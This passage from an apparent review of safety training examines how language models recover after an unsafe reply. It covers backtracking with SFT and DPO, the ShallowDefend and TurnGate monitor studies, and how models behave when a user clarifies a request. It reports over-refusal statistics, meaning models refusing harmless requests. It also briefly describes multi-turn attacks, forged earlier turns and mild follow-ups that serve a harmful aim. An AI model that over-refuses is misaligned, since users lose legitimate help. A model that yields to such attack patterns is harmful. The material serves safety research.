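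A round of DPO followed. In some pairs, the preferred reply began unsafely, then reset and gave a safe answer, while the rejected reply was unsafe throughout. In others, the preferred reply was safe throughout, while the rejected reply began safely, then reset halfway and turned unsafe. Both replies in a pair share the same opening, which cancels in the DPO loss, so neither kind of pair directly trains the model to start safely.

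The researchers fine-tuned base models that had no earlier safety training and tested them on 1,033 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of final replies that were unsafe and how often the backtracking models reset.

| Model and training | Unsafe, ordinary training | Unsafe, backtracking | Replies with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, SFT | 10.6 | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SFT and DPO | 10.8 | 6.1 | 60.6 |
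| Llama-3-8B, SFT | 5.3 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT and DPO | 5.2 | 1.5 | 49.9 |

The SFT results give the clearest evidence about first replies. Llama almost never reset after SFT, so nearly all its replies were first attempts. Even if every reset had hidden an unsafe draft, only 5.0% of its first attempts would have been unsafe, compared with 5.3% after ordinary training. Under the same assumption, Gemma's rate would have been 11.4%, compared with 10.6%, so it may have increased slightly. Recovery examples combined with plain safe replies therefore did little or nothing to encourage unsafe first replies.

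The DPO rows are harder to interpret. Llama reset in half of its replies, although the ordinary model gave unsafe replies only 5.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some resets followed a safe draft. Others may have followed unsafe openings that the model would otherwise have avoided, and the reset rate doesn't distinguish these cases. In one of their examples, the discarded draft is only the word "Sure".

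When software deletes the draft, the main drawback is delay. Users waited about a second longer for the first useful word on the safety tests, and the models almost never reset on other tasks. A habit of giving an unsafe first reply and then correcting it would do much more harm in a multi-turn dialogue, because the user has already read the reply by the time the assistant withdraws it.

Recovery data can also lower the quality of ordinary replies if the dialogues in it are poor. In later work on backtracking, *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) let a model return to any point in its reply, so that one toxic sentence wouldn't force it to delete pages of good text. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) then used LMSYS, a chat benchmark, to test a model trained with that method's data recipe. A stronger model rated its answers significantly worse than those of a standard instruction-tuned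 model.

Tests of newer recovery methods mostly show safer first replies. Peng and colleagues tested RECAP on StrongREJECT, a set of directly harmful requests, with no reasoning inserted at test time. Its safety scores were over 3% higher than those of every other method they compared, including the same kind of reinforcement learning without inserted reasoning. Ackerman and Panickssery trained a model on safe replies after long harmful histories, and it also became slightly safer on harmful questions with no history. Zhang and colleagues' Self-ReSET paper gives one example of a trained model reasoning safely from the start, which is too little to establish a trend.

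RECAP also provides the clearest sign that the concern is real, since safety fell when every harmful training request was paired with unsafe reasoning. Late refusal therefore seems to result from leaving out first-request examples rather than from recovery training itself.

### How a history can trigger refusals

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal in general to the harmless wording in harmful training requests. The model learns to associate this wording with refusal, along with the harmful wording, and then refuses harmless requests that share it. An unsafe assistant turn could become a particularly strong trigger for refusal because it may run to hundreds of tokens and rarely appears in ordinary chat data.

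In *SaFeRDialogues*, Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021) describe a model that learned an unintended cue of this kind. They trained chatbots to apologise when someone objected to an offensive remark, and mixed these dialogues with ordinary conversations. In one version, only the ordinary conversations included short descriptions of the speakers, and the model apparently learned to apologise when the descriptions were missing. It used the word "sorry" in 25% of its replies to general conversation, and only 40% of those uses were appropriate.

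The researchers removed the descriptions from the ordinary conversations too. The word then appeared in 6.1% of ordinary replies, compared with 4.7% for the original model, and still appeared in 98.4% of replies to real objections. A developer can do the same with safety data by making harmful and harmless dialogues differ only in the feature that should decide the answer.

### Matching harmless dialogues to harmful ones

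*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on equal numbers of harmful and harmless dialogues. The harmful ones came from five multi-turn attack methods. The harmless ones came from UltraChat, a large chat dataset, and were matched to the attacks in form and number of turns, so a model couldn't use a dialogue's length or layout to decide whether to refuse.

At each turn, the model writes down what the user seems to want, chooses "comply" or "refuse", and then replies. Reinforcement learning rewards only the last turn. In one version, the model earns a reward if its choice matches the known nature of the conversation and it writes an actual reply. In the other, a separate model judges the reply, and the trained model can also choose to redirect the user safely.

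The table compares these versions with SFT on safe replies to the same dialogues. Safety is the average percentage of safe replies on five multi-turn tests. The last two columns give over-refusal on XSTest and XSB, which contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Model and training | Safe replies | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 59.9 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
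| SFT | 75.9 | 14.0 | 45.6 |
| Reward for the right choice | 90.4 | 20.4 | 54.4 |
| Reward from a judge | 92.9 | 21.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 46.1 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| SFT | 59.9 | 17.6 | 40.9 |
| Reward for the right choice | 93.4 | 26.4 | 56.8 |
| Reward from a judge | 87.6 | 16.8 | 42.6 |

The method made models much safer than SFT did, and on Qwen the judge version did so with about the same over-refusal. But over-refusal still rose despite the matching. After training with either reward, both models refused at least 42% of the harmless requests in XSB. Using a larger share of harmless dialogues reduced over-refusal only slightly. Spreading the reward over all turns reduced it more but made the model less safe.

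One likely reason is that the attacks still concerned dangerous topics while UltraChat covers everyday ones, so alarming words could still trigger a refusal. RECAP's training data, by contrast, included harmless requests that models often refuse, some with inserted reasoning in favour of refusal. Helpfulness scores on over-refusal tests were 7.8% higher than after training without any inserted reasoning.

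The ShallowDefend results also don't settle how training affects harmless follow-ups, because XSTest and XSB use single requests and don't test how a model treats a harmless message after an unsafe turn. The training data doesn't cover this case either. Every harmful dialogue ends in a harmful request and every harmless one in a harmless request, so a model that refuses after any suspicious history still earns full reward. The earlier assistant turns were also the trained model's own replies, and the researchers did not insert unsafe ones.

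### Refusing too early or too late

A label for a whole conversation doesn't say when the assistant should have refused. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, trained a monitor called TurnGate to find that moment. TurnGate is separate from the chat model. It reads the conversation and each proposed reply, and either lets the reply through or blocks it. The right turn to block is:

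$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \mathrm{Suff}(h_{t-1}, q_t, \tilde r_t, g) = 1\,\}$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the history, $q_t$ the user's new message, $\tilde r_t$ the proposed reply and $g$ the harmful goal. $\mathrm{Suff}$ equals 1 if the conversation, including the proposed reply, would give a capable person enough information to achieve $g$. If the unsafe reply in the worked example already contains usable instructions, $t^*$ is 1 and the refusal in the second turn is too late.

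The dataset contains 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity. The harmless ones use similar technical language, which removes a cue for harm that probably remained in ShallowDefend. The table compares the performance of versions of the monitor trained in different ways. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns refer to harmful dialogues.

| Training | Harmless dialogues left alone | Blocked too early | Blocked at the right turn | Blocked too late or never |
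|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, one label per dialogue | 60.9 | 62.9 | 28.2 | 8.9 |
| SFT, a label for each turn | 93.0 | 9.8 | 16.3 | 73.8 |
| SFT, weighted by the cost of errors | 84.0 | 27.8 | 34.3 | 37.9 |
| TurnGate (adds reinforcement learning) | 83.4 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 17.7 |

With one label per dialogue, the monitor caught most attacks but interrupted 39% of harmless conversations. With a label for each turn, it almost never interrupted them but missed most attacks. TurnGate balanced these errors better by penalising each kind separately, though it still blocked four in ten harmful dialogues too early.

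Early blocking does little harm when the user is an attacker, but a harmless user may ask the same opening questions. This suggests that training data should place the first refusal at the turn where the reply would become dangerous and keep the good answers before that turn as training targets. The results come from a monitor, so they are stronger evidence for the value of labeling each turn than for any prediction about how a chat model would behave after SFT.

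### Becoming helpful after a refusal

A cautious model stays more useful if it changes course once the user explains a harmless purpose. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useless but Safe?* on 14 models, using 398 requests that looked harmful but had a harmless purpose. After the model replied, a simulated user explained the purpose, reworded the request, pushed back or just acknowledged the reply.

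For each request, the researchers listed the harmless information the user needed, about 18 items on average. They measured what share of these items the model provided at any point in the conversation. A judge model scored every reply for harm from 1 to 5, and a conversation counted as harmful if any reply scored 4 or more. The table gives both results as percentages for five of the models, after the first reply and after a conversation in which the user clarified the purpose.

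| Model | Information provided, first reply | Information provided, after clarification | Harmful, first reply | Harmful, after clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 49.9 | 7.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 65.4 | 4.3 | 22.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5 | 52.5 | 5.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 | 57.4 | 18.1 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6 | 75.2 | 9.4 | 65.0 |

All 14 models became more helpful. Longer conversations give a model more chances to provide both useful and harmful information, but length explains only part of the change. The share of information provided rose by 24 to 51 points with clarification and by 5 to 20 points without it. Conversations that opened with an outright refusal gained the most. They also ended up about as harmful as those that opened with a partial answer, so the initial refusal gave no lasting protection.

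The user's follow-up strongly affected the next reply. Explaining the purpose raised the information in that reply by 16.4 points relative to a model's average and raised harm by 0.32 on the five-point scale. Asking again with the harmless purpose stated first raised information by a similar amount, but raised harm by 0.84. Pushing back without new information lowered the reply's information by 7.1 points. Developers could write training dialogues that follow this pattern, in which the assistant helps after a credible explanation and keeps refusing if the user merely insists.

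These results are encouraging for harmless follow-ups, but they don't cover conversations where the assistant has already given an unsafe reply. The tested models wrote the earlier assistant turns and usually began cautiously, and the researchers inserted no harmful replies. A model might recover well from its own refusal and still refuse too many harmless requests after an unsafe turn.

### Choosing the reply after an unsafe turn

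Suppose the assistant in the worked example has just given harmful instructions. The developer masks that reply and has to choose what to train the model on next.

| Target turn | The user's next request | Example of a target reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | More detail about the second step | "I can't help with that." |
| Refusal that acknowledges the mistake | More detail about the second step | "I shouldn't have given those instructions, and I won't add to them." |
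| Help with a harmless new request | A shorter version of a cover letter | "Here is a shorter version that keeps your main points." |

A plain refusal is the easiest choice because the red-teaming log often already contains one. But it doesn't explain the change in the assistant's behavior, and a user may point out that the assistant was helping a moment ago. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when an assistant repeats a refusal word for word, the user either escalates or leaves. It recommends acknowledging the user's point of view and offering a way forward.

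Safe help can also be a better training target than a bare refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compared models trained on each, using prompts from ChatGPT. The models trained on safe, partial help gave safer replies to requests with both harmless and harmful uses. They were about as safe as the refusal-trained models on plainly malicious requests, and their replies were more helpful. This supports adding a safe alternative to the refusal in the worked example, although the comparison didn't test recovery from an earlier mistake.

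*SaFeRDialogues* is an early study of replies that acknowledge a mistake. The researchers took conversation excerpts ending in an unsafe message from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogues dataset. One crowdworker objected to the message, and another wrote a polite reply that accepted the criticism. Fine-tuning a chatbot of 2.7 billion parameters on the resulting 7,881 dialogues raised the share of apologies after an objection from 19.2% to about 90%. In 83% of comparisons, human judges thought the fine-tuned model's reply was more likely than the original model's to lead to a civil conversation.

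The model could also return to normal conversation. In one example, it apologised for agreeing that a goldfish would make good food, then answered a question about what it liked doing with pets. Its main fault was apologising too readily. When a user called the historical exclusion of women from voting sexist, the model apologised as if the user had accused it. Its five most common replies made up 85% of its responses to objections.

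Ung and colleagues acknowledge that the apology doesn't prevent the original failure. The model can generate a promise to reflect on a remark and then repeat it, because training has changed only its response to criticism. Training on a safety dataset of only acknowledgements would leave the same weakness, so the dataset also needs refusals of the original request.

In their dialogues, the user objects to the unsafe message. In red-teaming logs, the user usually asks for more, so the assistant has to recognise the mistake without being told. The training data should include acknowledgements only after replies that were clearly unsafe, or the model may learn to apologise for good answers. Since an attacker can forge the earlier turn, the model can use neutral wording such as "Those instructions are unsafe, and I won't add to them" to avoid admitting to something it may not have written.

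Examples in which the assistant helps with a harmless new request directly counter the lesson that a bad history always calls for refusal. A developer can create them by adding an unrelated question and a good answer to a masked dialogue.

Some follow-ups look harmless but still serve the aim of an earlier harmful request. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test with images and text, includes dialogues that begin with an openly harmful request and continue with technical questions that would each pass a safety check alone. If a developer adds only harmless follow-ups with helpful answers, the model may learn that a milder tone is enough to get help. The data also needs follow-ups like those in MTMCS-Bench, with refusals as their targets.

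Tests for this side effect need careful controls, because almost any earlier exchange can change a model's answer. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine models for contentious opinions. After refusing a more extreme version of the request, some models answered the milder one more often and others less often. All nine complied less often after answering a harmless factual question.

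A developer should test the same harmless request alone, after a harmless exchange and after an unsafe turn, both before and after recovery training. If training increases refusals only when the request follows an unsafe turn, the model has probably learned to treat the history as a reason to refuse. If refusals increase in all three settings, this suggests general over-refusal, which adding more harmless follow-ups to the training data may not fix.
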